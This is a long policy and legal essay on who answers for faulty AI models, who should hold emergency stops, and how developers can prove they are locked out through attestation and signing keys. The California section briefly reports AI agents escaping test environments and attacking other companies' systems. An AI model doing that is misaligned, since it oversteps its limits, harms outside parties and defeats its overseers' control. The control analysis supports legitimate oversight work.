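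Suppose the booking model has a rarer fault than the one behind the 40-room order. It spoils 1 in 1,000 of the 20,000 bookings made each month, and each spoiled booking costs somebody $12,000. The expected loss is 20 × $12,000, or $240,000 a month. Suspending the model until engineers fix it would cost everyone involved $50,000 in total. If the developer knows about the fault, it should suspend the model. At these figures, suspension would be worthwhile for any fault that spoiled more than about 1 booking in 4,800.

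Now suppose the developer is unsure whether the fault exists. It can run a test for $2,000 that would settle the matter.

| What the developer knows | Chance that the fault exists | Expected monthly loss if it does nothing | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its tests have confirmed the fault | 100% | $240,000 | Suspend the model |
| One customer has complained | 10% | $24,000 | Run the test, but don't suspend yet |
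| Nobody has complained | 0.5% | $1,200 | Neither |

After one complaint, the expected loss is less than the $50,000 cost of suspending the model. The developer would need to believe that the fault was at least 21% likely before suspending it without a test. But if a test confirmed the fault, the developer could spend $50,000 to avoid a $240,000 loss, saving $190,000. A 10% chance of that saving is worth $19,000, far more than the test costs. With no complaints, the test would be worth only $950.

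The formula therefore doesn't excuse a developer that ignores a complaint, because a reasonable developer would have run the test.

Cheaper precautions can change the result. If the developer could block the faulty orders with a $5,000 filter, it should add the filter and leave the model running for the other 19,980 bookings. If it can't, an email warning costs almost nothing and would be worth sending after a single credible complaint.

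Courts rarely have figures this precise, and the method is harder to defend when someone has died. The agency's loss is also purely financial, so the agency would probably have to rely on its contract. A court could apply the same reasoning more directly if each spoiled booking caused an injury valued at $12,000.

### The incentive to give up access

The main objection to making responsibility follow control is that developers can avoid responsibility by giving up control. If the agency had downloaded the booking model, the developer couldn't have suspended it, and its only remaining duty might be to publish a warning. A developer that feared lawsuits might distribute software it couldn't fix, or keep its access but avoid reading the logs. Either choice could make customers less safe.

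A court case about cryptocurrency shows that giving up control can have legal benefits. Tornado Cash hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments. Its core is a set of programs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the ability to change or remove many of these programs. Two years later, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which North Korean hackers had used to launder stolen money.

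In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law covers foreigners' "property", and the court decided that the unchangeable programs weren't property because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The North Korean hackers could still use them despite the sanctions. The court left it to Congress to update the law.

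*Van Loon* leaves open whether the developers of unchangeable software are responsible for it. The court was interpreting the word "property" in one statute, and no victim was seeking compensation. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. He was prosecuted for his own conduct even though he had given up control of the programs.

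Under the EU Directive, developers also gain less than they might expect by giving up access. Doing so restores the defence that a defect arose later, but a downloaded model's weights don't change by themselves, so most of its faults exist from the start. The developer would remain liable for injuries from those faults and would have lost its best means of preventing them. It might also still meet the definition of control, because a developer that publishes new versions arguably has the ability to supply updates. Recital 51 would help it, though, if the agency didn't install them.

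The Directive leaves a gap by excluding free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. This exclusion probably covers a volunteer who releases a model for free, however dangerous the model is, but not a company that gives one away to attract paying customers. If a manufacturer builds the volunteer's model into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for the model's defects.

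Developers also have less reason to stay deliberately ignorant than the objection suggests. Under the Directive, a developer's actual ignorance is no defence, and a court can presume a defect if the product lacks legally required logging. Lawmakers can make it safer for developers to act on what they find. Under the Directive's recitals, a recall or an update should not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. American courts similarly restrict the use of later repairs as evidence of carelessness.

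The strongest reply is that releasing a model irreversibly is itself a decision that requires care. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that version 8 has the fault that costs $240,000 a month. If it hosts the model, it expects to find the fault after a month and suspend the model, for a total cost of $290,000. If customers download the model, they might keep using the faulty version for a year, at a cost of $2.88 million. The difference is $2.59 million, so at a 5% chance, allowing downloads adds about $130,000 to the expected cost. Unless the benefits of a downloadable version are worth at least that much, the developer is careless in releasing it, and it makes that decision while it still has full control of the model.

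*Operational Agency* proposes that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. A developer that included no way to stop or correct a dangerous system would have to explain why.

Strict liability would go further. The Solicitors Journal reports that a May 2026 discussion paper from a Singapore government agency considered this option and compared it to the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case more than 150 years old. Under that rule, a person who brings something dangerous onto their land for an unusual use may be liable if it escapes, even if they were careful. The comparison fits better when nobody can recall the model than when its developer can switch it off. Critics worry that strict liability would treat careful and careless developers alike and discourage useful systems.

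That worry is serious because the calculation has to include the benefits of downloadable models. The agency can keep its customers' data private, nobody can cut off its bookings during a contract dispute, and researchers can look for faults. For an ordinary booking model, those benefits could easily exceed $130,000. They would be much less likely to justify releasing a model that can break into computers, since a single attack could cost more than all the spoiled bookings combined.

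## Who should hold the emergency stop, and who answers for using it?

A developer that hosts a model can halt it in the middle of an attack, but someone has to decide to do so. That person may act too late, stop the model for no good reason, or do more damage by stopping it than letting it run would have done. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (October 2026) warned that lawmakers were demanding kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off, and what would justify using them.

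Who should hold an emergency stop can depend on what it shuts off, since the person who should be able to halt one travel agency's AI agent may not be the right person to halt a data centre.

### What a stop can act on

Suppose the travel agency's AI agent has begun placing one wrong order after another. Several parties could intervene, and each would leave something running.

| What someone stops | How, in the example | What keeps running |
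|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agency cancels the AI agent's payment card and passwords | The agent itself, with any permission that nobody cancelled |
| A running AI agent | The agency ends the task | Other agents, including any that this one started, and orders that hotels have accepted |
| A model served to customers | The developer withdraws version 8 | Ordinary software around the model, such as scheduled payments, and any downloaded copies |
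| A training run | The developer halts work on version 9 | Every version already released |
| A data centre | The host shuts down the computers | Copies of the model in other data centres |

Businesses can already buy tools for the narrower stops. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an AI agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs for its task. If the agency halted the agent and blocked its credentials, it would stop the wrong orders without affecting anyone else's bookings.

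The broader stops affect many people who have done nothing wrong, because a data centre that runs the booking model may also run a hospital's appointment system. A training run is usually the easiest to interrupt, because engineers save its progress regularly and can resume from the last save, losing mainly time and money. However, stopping the training of version 9 does not address a fault in version 8.

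### Stopping halfway

Suppose the AI agent is moving a tour group of 30 people to a better hotel, and the clerk presses stop after it has cancelled the old rooms but before it has booked the new ones. The group now has nowhere to sleep. If the agent had booked the new rooms first, the same stop would have left the agency paying for both hotels, which is much easier to fix.

Switching a system off is different from bringing it to a fail-safe state. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so the train stops if a hose bursts. That design works because a stationary train is usually safe. An aircraft can't safely stop in mid-air, so its fail-safe state has to keep it flying until it can land.

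For the booking agent, a reasonable fail-safe state would be to finish or undo the current step, make no new commitments, and give the clerk a list of what remains. The same design would be unsafe for an AI agent that was breaking into a hotel's computers, because the step it finished might be the one that jams the door locks. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows an emergency stop either to cut the power at once or to bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cut the power, depending on the danger. An AI agent could also have both kinds of stop, with a limit of perhaps a minute on the controlled one.

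Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". They must also be able to understand the system's limits and disregard its output. The article leaves the provider to work out what a safe state is, which seems right, since it will differ between a surgical robot and a program that ranks job applicants. But Article 14 is about people overseeing one system in use, and doesn't give any official the power to stop a model everywhere. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, it doesn't apply yet.

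### California's first attempt

California's 2024 bill *SB 1047* would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" before they began training. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and its derivatives, but only those the developer controlled. The limit was sensible, since a developer can't shut down copies that others have downloaded. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to stop a customer's model.

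The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models and let the attorney general sue developers. It would not have let any official order an immediate stop, so that decision would normally have stayed with the developer.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. R Street Institute's *California’s AI contradiction* quotes his objection to applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems. This objection applies better to the bill's audits than to its shutdown clause, because a stop that nobody uses doesn't restrict anything. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53, as amended that year, required developers only to disclose information about their ability to shut a model down, not to have that ability.

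Newsom returned to the idea after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. On 18 September 2026 he issued executive order N-9-26. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend how the law should require a kill switch. He also asked them how to bring in outside safety evaluators and widen the range of incidents that developers must report.

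### The November recommendations

Newsom released the agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Its four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser. According to the governor's summary, reprinted in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), developers would need independently verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

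Under California's proposal, the developer would have the first duty to contain a dangerous model. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the state would step in only if the danger was grave, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the developer could not or would not act. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an official would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that humans would lose control, before issuing an order. The official would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate what had happened.

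If a developer has lost the ability to stop its model, ordering it to do so achieves nothing. The state would have to reach whoever runs the computers. Al Bayan reports that developers would have to prepare their plans with cloud providers, and that the plans would cover halting training, disabling AI agents and restricting access. The state could then contact the cloud provider instead.

An order would take effect at once and remain in force while a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. This is hard to avoid, because a developer could otherwise keep a dangerous model running for months by appealing. But a wrong order would also deprive customers of the model until a judge looked at it.

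An untested shutdown plan is worth little. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have to show that they can shut down their models, and Al Bayan adds that independent testers would check the procedures periodically. But Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies that hire them. The report suggests that California consider assigning the auditors itself, which would remove much of that pressure.

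The state also has to know about an emergency. The recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe. The 15-day deadline would not have helped with the break-in at Hugging Face, which was over within days. A 24-hour deadline wouldn't have either if, as the attorney general alleges, OpenAI learned of the attack only from its victim.

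The paper acknowledges that copies already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable, and it treats a full shutdown as a last resort. For a downloadable model, the useful time to intervene is therefore before release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published the same day by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists safeguards for irreversible release separately from the power to halt deployment, and finds the UK's safeguards inadequate.

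### Will any of this become law?

The recommendations are not binding, and California has no such shutdown power. Saxena reported on 26 November, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, that Newsom's administration had drafted a bill and that Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office.

That timetable is very tight. Lawmakers were not due back in Sacramento until 7 December. In a regular session, the state constitution bars committees from hearing most new bills for 30 days, unless three-quarters of the relevant house's members waive the rule. Newsom could avoid the delay by calling a special session, which he suggested in September. If he runs out of time, the work would pass to his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to work quickly with the Legislature on "real shutdown authority".

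Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Lieu's office, the bill would require leading developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their advanced models. The option to throttle is useful because slowing a model down may give people time to investigate without cutting customers off. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs of possible supermajorities for kill switches in both parties. The bill would need large majorities because President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

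### How likely must the harm be?

Klaassen and Frazier's question about when to stop a system has a simple answer if everyone's costs count equally. Suppose the developer suspects that its model is helping AI agents break into hotels' computers. Stopping the model would cost everyone together $0.4 million, and the feared harm is $50 million. By the same reasoning as the Hand formula, stopping pays if the probability of the harm, *p*, satisfies

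*p* × $50 million > $0.4 million,

which means that *p* must be above 0.8%.

The developer may wait for a higher chance of harm before stopping the model. Suppose it would bear the whole cost of stopping but expects to bear only a quarter of the harm, because many victims will never sue. It then compares the $0.4 million cost of stopping with $12.5 million in harm, and waits until the chance of harm reaches 3.2%. At a 2% chance, the expected harm is $1 million and the developer should stop the model, but it keeps the model running because it expects to lose only $250,000 by doing so.

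Making the developer liable for all the harm would lower its threshold for stopping the system to a 0.8% risk of harm, provided it could pay. A firm with only $12.5 million can't lose more than that, however much a court awards, so it would still wait until the risk reached 3.2%. Compulsory insurance could help if the insurer could require a stop.

These figures also assume that the stop works perfectly. If half the harm would come from downloaded copies, stopping the hosted model prevents only $25 million of it, and the threshold for everyone together rises to 1.6%. If an abrupt stop would add $0.6 million in costs by stranding customers, the total cost is $1 million and the threshold is 2%, even without downloaded copies. A good fail-safe state would avoid that extra cost, making it reasonable to stop earlier.

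An official with the power to stop the model could have the opposite bias. She doesn't lose revenue when it stops, but the public will blame her for a disaster. If she counts only a tenth of the cost of stopping, she will stop the model when the chance of harm is 0.08%, even though the expected harm is then $40,000 and stopping costs $400,000.

California's proposed power would not correct the developer's delay in this example. State law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, so a $50 million harm is far too small to qualify. Even for a larger harm, a court might not accept a 2% chance as compelling evidence of an imminent threat. There are good reasons to limit an emergency power this way, but with these limits the developer's decision about most harms will still depend on what it expects to pay.

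### The developer, the deployer, the state or a joint body

The agency should control the emergency stop for its own AI agent. It knows what it asked for, can cancel a payment card in seconds, and bears most of the cost of a mistake. But it sees only its own bookings, so if 50 agencies each get one strange order, they may all fail to realise that the model is at fault.

The developer can see that pattern if it reads its logs, and it can withdraw the model from all 50 agencies. It also understands better than anyone else what a stop will interrupt. The threshold example shows why the developer shouldn't be the only one who holds the emergency stop.

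OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosts, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. Applied to emergency stops, this principle would mean that whoever runs a part of the system holds the stop for it. This is a good starting point, but it leaves open what should happen when that party refuses to act.

The main argument for giving the state the power to stop an AI system is that people outside these companies would suffer the harm. They have no contract with the developer and no say in its decisions, but they can vote. The House of Commons committee argues that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept, and it criticises the UK's lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment.

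The US government's June 2026 order that led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows the risk of letting a government hold the emergency stop without clear rules. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the order a "standardless export letter". Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting at the time, so it was hard to be sure the order was only about safety. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* points out that the shutdown cut off users in the UK without warning, and they have no vote in American elections.

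Anthropic's leaders don't altogether reject giving the state power to stop a model. Rozenshtein quotes an essay from that month in which Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model's deployment if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Responding to California's report, Tino Cuéllar, the company's chief global affairs officer, was encouraged by the progress on issues such as independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio, but he took no position on the shutdown power in the statement it reports.

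A joint body could make political misuse harder. PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* describes a 2024 proposal under which several outside regulators would have to approve certain risky training runs, similar to the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The proposal also included chips that stop working or slow down unless a regulator periodically renews their licence. Slashdot reports a warning in the proposal that criminals could attack such a mechanism, and one successful attack might disable many harmless computers.

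The comparison with nuclear weapons supports joint approval for starting something dangerous, but not for stopping it. Suppose three officials share the stop, and each has a 90% chance of being reachable within an hour. If all three must agree, the chance of reaching them in time is 73%. If any one can act, the chance of reaching at least one is 99.9%. It would be better to let any one of them stop the model and require all three to agree before it restarts. False alarms would be more common, and a single official with a grudge could abuse the power, so a stop order should lapse quickly unless the other two confirm it.

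California's arrangement, in which the developer acts first and the state is a backup, seems better than giving the stop to either alone. The arrangement would be safer still if an order expired after perhaps three days unless a judge renewed it. The June order kept one model from the public for 18 days, which would have been harder if the government had needed to justify the order to a judge in the first week.

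### Who pays for a wrongful stop?

A stop can be reasonable even if the feared harm would never have happened. If officials stop 100 models that each have a 2% chance of causing the $50 million harm, about 98 of the stops will have been unnecessary. Together, the stops will still have been worthwhile, because they cost $40 million and prevent an expected $100 million of harm. A stop should therefore count as wrongful only if the evidence at the time didn't justify it.

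If the developer wrongly suspends its own model, customers can claim compensation under their contracts, though many contracts limit the amount. If the developer stops the model because of a government order, the contract will often excuse it from all liability. The travel agency would then have to seek compensation from the state, with little chance of success. During the Second World War, the US government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more urgent work. The Supreme Court held in 1958 that the government owed the mine owners no compensation. California also generally protects officials from lawsuits over decisions that the law leaves to their judgment.

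The loss from a wrongful order would therefore probably stay with whoever suffered it, including small deployers that had nothing to do with the danger. A fairer law would make the state compensate everyone who lost money if no reasonable official would have given the order. This would also give officials a reason to take the losses from a stop seriously. If the order was reasonable but the developer had made it necessary by ignoring warnings, the developer should compensate its customers. California's report proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund public computing, and a similar charge could cover losses that are nobody's fault.

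### Who pays for a failure to stop?

A developer that knowingly keeps a dangerous model running shouldn't be able to defend itself by saying that California never ordered a shutdown. American courts generally treat compliance with regulations as evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it, and officials will often know less about the model than its developer does. A deployer can be at fault too. If the travel agency's manager saw the wrong orders arriving and left the payment card active because it was a busy week, the agency would have trouble blaming the developer for later orders.

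The state will rarely have to compensate victims when it fails to act. California law protects public bodies from liability for failing to enforce a law, so a victim would probably lose even if an official had received a clear warning and done nothing. Officials who could be sued for every disaster might order far too many shutdowns, but this protection leaves victims dependent on the developer's assets or insurance. As proposed, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate after shutdown orders. Investigating serious incidents in which nobody gave an order would be at least as useful.

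Inside the developer, the decision to stop a model may fall to an engineer on duty at night. If she stops it needlessly, her employer loses money and can blame her, but if she waits for a manager to wake up, the harm may already be done. She needs written authority to stop the model by herself, a rule for when to use it, and protection from dismissal if she follows the rule and the danger turns out not to be real.

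## How can a developer prove that it has been locked out?

Judge Lin accepted Anthropic's sworn evidence that it could not access the Pentagon's copy of Claude, but most customers will never get sworn evidence from a developer. They need evidence they can check themselves, and the statement "we have no access" is too vague to check.

Suppose the travel agency moves its AI agent to a rented cloud computer. The developer installs the booking model there and says that it is now locked out. It could be making any of five claims:

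- No login: nobody at the developer can connect to the computer and give it commands.
- No reading of data: nobody there can see the agency's requests or the model's answers.
- No change without consent: the developer can't alter the model, its instructions or the software around it unless the agency agrees.
- No remote stop: the developer can't halt the system.
- No unrecorded way back in: the developer can't regain any of these powers without leaving a record that the agency can see.

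A developer can be locked out in one way but not in another. A developer with no login may still receive customers' requests in automatic error reports, and one that can't read anything may still be able to stop the model by cancelling a licence. The claim that the developer can't change the system probably matters most, because a developer that can install new software can often use it to regain the other powers.

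### From promises to proof

A promise is the weakest evidence. A contract is stronger because breaking it can cost the developer money, but the agency first has to find out about the breach.

An outside auditor can check a developer's claims, but only on particular questions. Apple publishes quarterly audit reports on Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI models on personal data. Apple says the reports cover how it sets up, checks and protects the computers, and that the auditor gives no opinion on its AI services. A firm can also combine an audit with a contract. Amazon's cloud business guarantees in its service terms that its operators have no access to one of its systems, and an outside firm has checked the claim, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the developer Anthropic.

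Access logs can run continuously, but they show only who used the means of access being logged. Technical proof aims to show that the developer has no means of access at all. Mortensen (2025), in a talk on Apple's service, similarly distinguishes forbidding an action from removing the ability to do it.

| Claim | Promise or contract | Audit | Access logs | Technical proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No login | Staff won't log in | The auditor found no staff accounts | Nobody has logged in | The running software has no login program |
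| No reading of data | Staff won't look | The auditor found no copies leaving | Nobody has opened the data | Only software that the agency has checked can decrypt the data |
| No change without consent | The developer will ask first | Past updates had approval | Each update has an approval next to it | The computer rejects updates that the agency hasn't signed |
| No remote stop | The developer won't suspend the system | The auditor found no stop command | Nobody has used one | Partial at best, because somebody supplies the power and the network |
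| No unrecorded way back in | The developer will disclose any access | The auditor found no hidden accounts | Little, since a hidden entrance can bypass the log | Software gets no secrets unless its fingerprint is on a public list |

### Checking what a distant computer is running

Technical proof usually depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that should prevent even the machine's operator from reading or changing the code it runs. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that such an environment encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it.

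The agency still has to find out which code is inside. It can do this by remote attestation, in which the chip sends a signed statement of what it is running:

1. The developer publishes the source code of the program that will run the model.
2. The cloud computer loads the program, and the chip calculates its fingerprint. This is a short string of characters, and changing a single letter of the program would produce a different one.
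3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer. The signed statement also contains a new public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the program inside the chip can open.
4. The agency builds its own copy of the program from the published code and calculates the fingerprint that the chip ought to have reported.
5. The agency checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.
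6. If they match, the agency uses the public key to send its secrets, such as its hotel passwords and the key to its customer files. If they don't match, it sends nothing.

The last step lets attestation block access as well as produce a certificate. If the developer later adds a login program, the fingerprint changes, and the altered program can't obtain the agency's secrets when it starts.

A small travel agency is unlikely to do this work itself. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the body that develops internet standards, separates the "verifier", who assesses the chip's statement, from the "relying party", who decides whether to trust the computer. The agency could hire a security firm as its verifier, but would then have to trust that firm.

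The agency also needs to know what the fingerprint covers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose program that can load many different models, so its fingerprint might be the same for version 7 of the booking model and the faulty version 8. To detect that change, the agency also needs a fingerprint of the weights. Attackers can exploit the lack of one. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an attack the firm developed that swaps a model's weights as a computer loads them.

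### Why several people should build the same program

The chip takes the fingerprint of a finished program, but people read source code. Turning source code into a program is called building, and two people who build the same code often get slightly different files, perhaps because each file records the time it was made. The files' fingerprints then differ even though nobody has tampered with anything.

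A reproducible build removes these differences. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* requires that anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce "bit-by-bit identical copies". Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that every stage must be reproducible, including packaging the finished program.

If only the developer builds the program, the agency can't rule out that the developer added a login. If only the cloud company builds it, the developer has a similar worry about its weights. Each of them should therefore build a copy, compare it with the published one and then discard it. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* notes that this lets several parties agree on the correct result and treat any other result as suspect. If a program isn't reproducible, specialists can use analysis software to compare the finished file with the source code, but that seems harder for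 a travel agency to arrange.

Someone also has to read the code, because an exact copy of a program that contains a login for the developer will contain that login too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic would allow the developer and the cloud company to share the code privately or publish it. Only publication lets the agency, whose customers' data is at stake, examine the code or choose who examines it.

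### Public lists of versions

Even after the agency carefully checks a program, the developer could replace it or give one customer a special version. A transparency log makes both harder to hide. It is a public list of program fingerprints, and the developer can add entries but can't remove any without detection. The agency's software refuses to send secrets to a computer unless its program's fingerprint is on the list.

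A developer could still add a login program, but it would have to publish that program's fingerprint in a permanent public record. The record deters developers only if somebody checks new entries. Google uses such a record for Private AI Compute, its service for processing sensitive data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that users' devices will be able to check the server's software before sending anything, and that only those devices will hold the keys to a planned store of personal information.

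### Two keys out of three

With a public list, the agency can see an update but can't refuse it. For the agency to refuse an update, the computer has to require approval from someone besides the developer. For example, the developer, the agency and an outside auditor could each hold a signing key, and the protected software would install an update only if at least two of them had signed it.

| Who signs | What they could install | Who can't prevent it |
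|---|---|---|
| Developer and agency | A routine update that both want | Auditor |
| Developer and auditor | An urgent security fix, or a change that the agency opposes | Agency |
| Agency and auditor | An earlier version, or software that removes the developer's error reports | Developer |

Under this rule, the developer could not have acted alone to replace version 7 late on a Monday night. The agency and the auditor could have restored version 7 without waiting for the developer, if they had kept a copy. The auditor can't install anything alone, but it decides whenever the other two disagree.

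The rule doesn't prove that nothing will change without the agency's consent, because the developer and the auditor can outvote the agency. That is a serious weakness if the developer pays the auditor. An agency that wants a veto should require its own signature plus one of the other two. It would then have to respond quickly, because nobody could install a security fix while its manager was away.

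Requiring all three signatures would give every party a veto, but one lost key would stop all updates. If each party independently has a 5% chance of losing its key in a given year, the chance that at least one key is lost is about 14%. The chance of losing two or more, which would block a 2-of-3 system, is about 0.7%. If each key also has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that thieves could install an update is about 14% when any one key is enough and about 0.7% when two are required.

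The rule for releasing a decryption key also needs protection, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit it can in effect decrypt whatever the key protects. If one administrator can change the rule from "two of three" to "one of three", the agency should treat that administrator as holding all the keys. The people in charge must also withdraw approval from old versions with known security flaws, because an attacker could otherwise load one, pass attestation and collect the secrets.

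Bee, an Amazon company, makes a wristband that records conversations for a personal AI agent. Korshakov (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence for an Always-On Personal Agent*, explains that Bee's engineers can't release software unless a separate Amazon team approves it. This protects users well against a rogue engineer but less well against Amazon, which employs both teams.

Bee also gives its users a way to stop the agent. The user's phone keeps the only permanent copy of the key to the user's data, and releases copies to Bee's servers after attestation. The servers' copies expire after seven days, so the agent loses access to the data if the phone stops renewing the key. Korshakov says 24 hours would have been too short, because people sometimes don't open their phones for a day.

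### An AI agent that changed its own passwords

Developers normally know the passwords to their agents' accounts, and a promise to forget a password doesn't prove that they have lost access. In 2024 a team that included members of the AI company Nous Research tried to prove that nobody was secretly writing an AI agent's posts on Twitter. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates the agent's launch to 29 October. It was called TEE_HEE, after the abbreviation for a trusted execution environment.

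The team gave the login details of an email account to a program inside a trusted execution environment. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and replaced the password with one it had generated. It then logged in to Twitter, changed the password there, and linked the Twitter account to the email address. It removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions, because the team could have used any of these to get back in. Finally, it obtained an access token, which let the agent post every 30 minutes.

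Immediately after changing the password, the program requested a signed statement from the chip, with the account's name included in it. An outsider could therefore link the fingerprint to the program that had taken over that account and compare the fingerprint with the published code.

The arrangement lasted seven days. The program then printed the passwords to a log that the team could read, so they could recover the accounts or hand them to another AI agent. The team had announced this beforehand, so it was retained access but not a backdoor. It was also prudent, because a fault in the program could otherwise have locked them out of the accounts permanently.

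The team admitted that they could halt the agent by unplugging the one machine it ran on. A bigger weakness, which they also acknowledged, was that the model that wrote the posts ran outside the protected environment where the passwords were kept. The program reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to AI models, and the team had to trust OpenRouter to handle those requests faithfully. Someone outside could therefore have changed what TEE_HEE said without logging in to its account. The team's post also has "TODO" where it should explain how to get the packaged program and the system it ran on, so a reader could not have made the whole comparison from the post alone.

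The experiment is therefore good evidence that the team had no login for a week, but much weaker evidence about who could influence the posts. People wrote TEE_HEE's program, and the attestation concerns whether they could interfere after starting it. Nous Research therefore goes too far when it calls an AI agent without such a proof "a sophisticated puppet".

### Apple's rule against privileged access

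Private Cloud Compute handles requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or other Apple device can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements for the system. The servers must use personal data only to answer the request and then delete it. Technology, not just company policy, must enforce the guarantees. Staff must have no privileged access to running servers, attackers must not be able to single out a particular user, and outside researchers must be able to verify these protections.

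Under the rule on privileged access, Apple's engineers can't bypass the privacy protections even during a severe outage, when engineers at most cloud companies could log in with special privileges and look around. Apple left out the usual debugging tools and the remote shell, a program for typing commands from a distance. It also left out general-purpose logging, so only measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave a server. The servers reject any additional software while they are running. These restrictions presumably make some faults harder to diagnose, but they protect privacy much more strongly than telling staff not to look.

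A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers with a fingerprint on Apple's public list can read it. Apple promised to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days, so devices may trust a version for some time before researchers can see it. Apple publishes the finished programs but only part of their source code. Outsiders can confirm that the servers run the published programs, but they can't rebuild all of them from source as the travel agency did in the attestation example.

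Apple makes up for some of this by paying people to look for faults. It offers up to $1 million for the most serious kind (*Security research on Private Cloud Compute*), and one researcher received $150,000 for a flaw in 2026 (Belfiore, 2026, *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private*). Trail of Bits considered the original design far better than many others.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using chips from Nvidia, Intel and Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company keeps a permanent list of the machines it uses. For components that could leak personal data, attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so a dishonest statement from one should not be enough to pass attestation. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) pointed out that the full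 protections were not in place at the start. Apple planned to add them during testing.

Google now hosts some of the servers, but Apple "retains complete control over PCC software". The design offers strong evidence that Apple's staff can't log in or read requests, and it makes secret updates difficult. But it doesn't show that Apple needs anyone's consent to change the software. Apple alone approves each version, and a user who dislikes an update can only stop sending requests.

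### Can the developer still withhold the key?

Apple controls both the model and the software that runs it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic address a harder case, in which the developer, the customer and the cloud company don't trust one another. The travel agency, for example, wants to keep its bookings private, the developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the cloud company wants to assure them both that it can't see the bookings or the weights.

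Their design stores the weights encrypted. A key server, a computer that guards decryption keys, releases the key only after checking the chip's signed statement. The agency can also encrypt its requests so that only the protected program can open them. But this protection is optional. In a simpler version, the cloud company decrypts the requests before passing them to the program, so the agency should ask which version it is buying.

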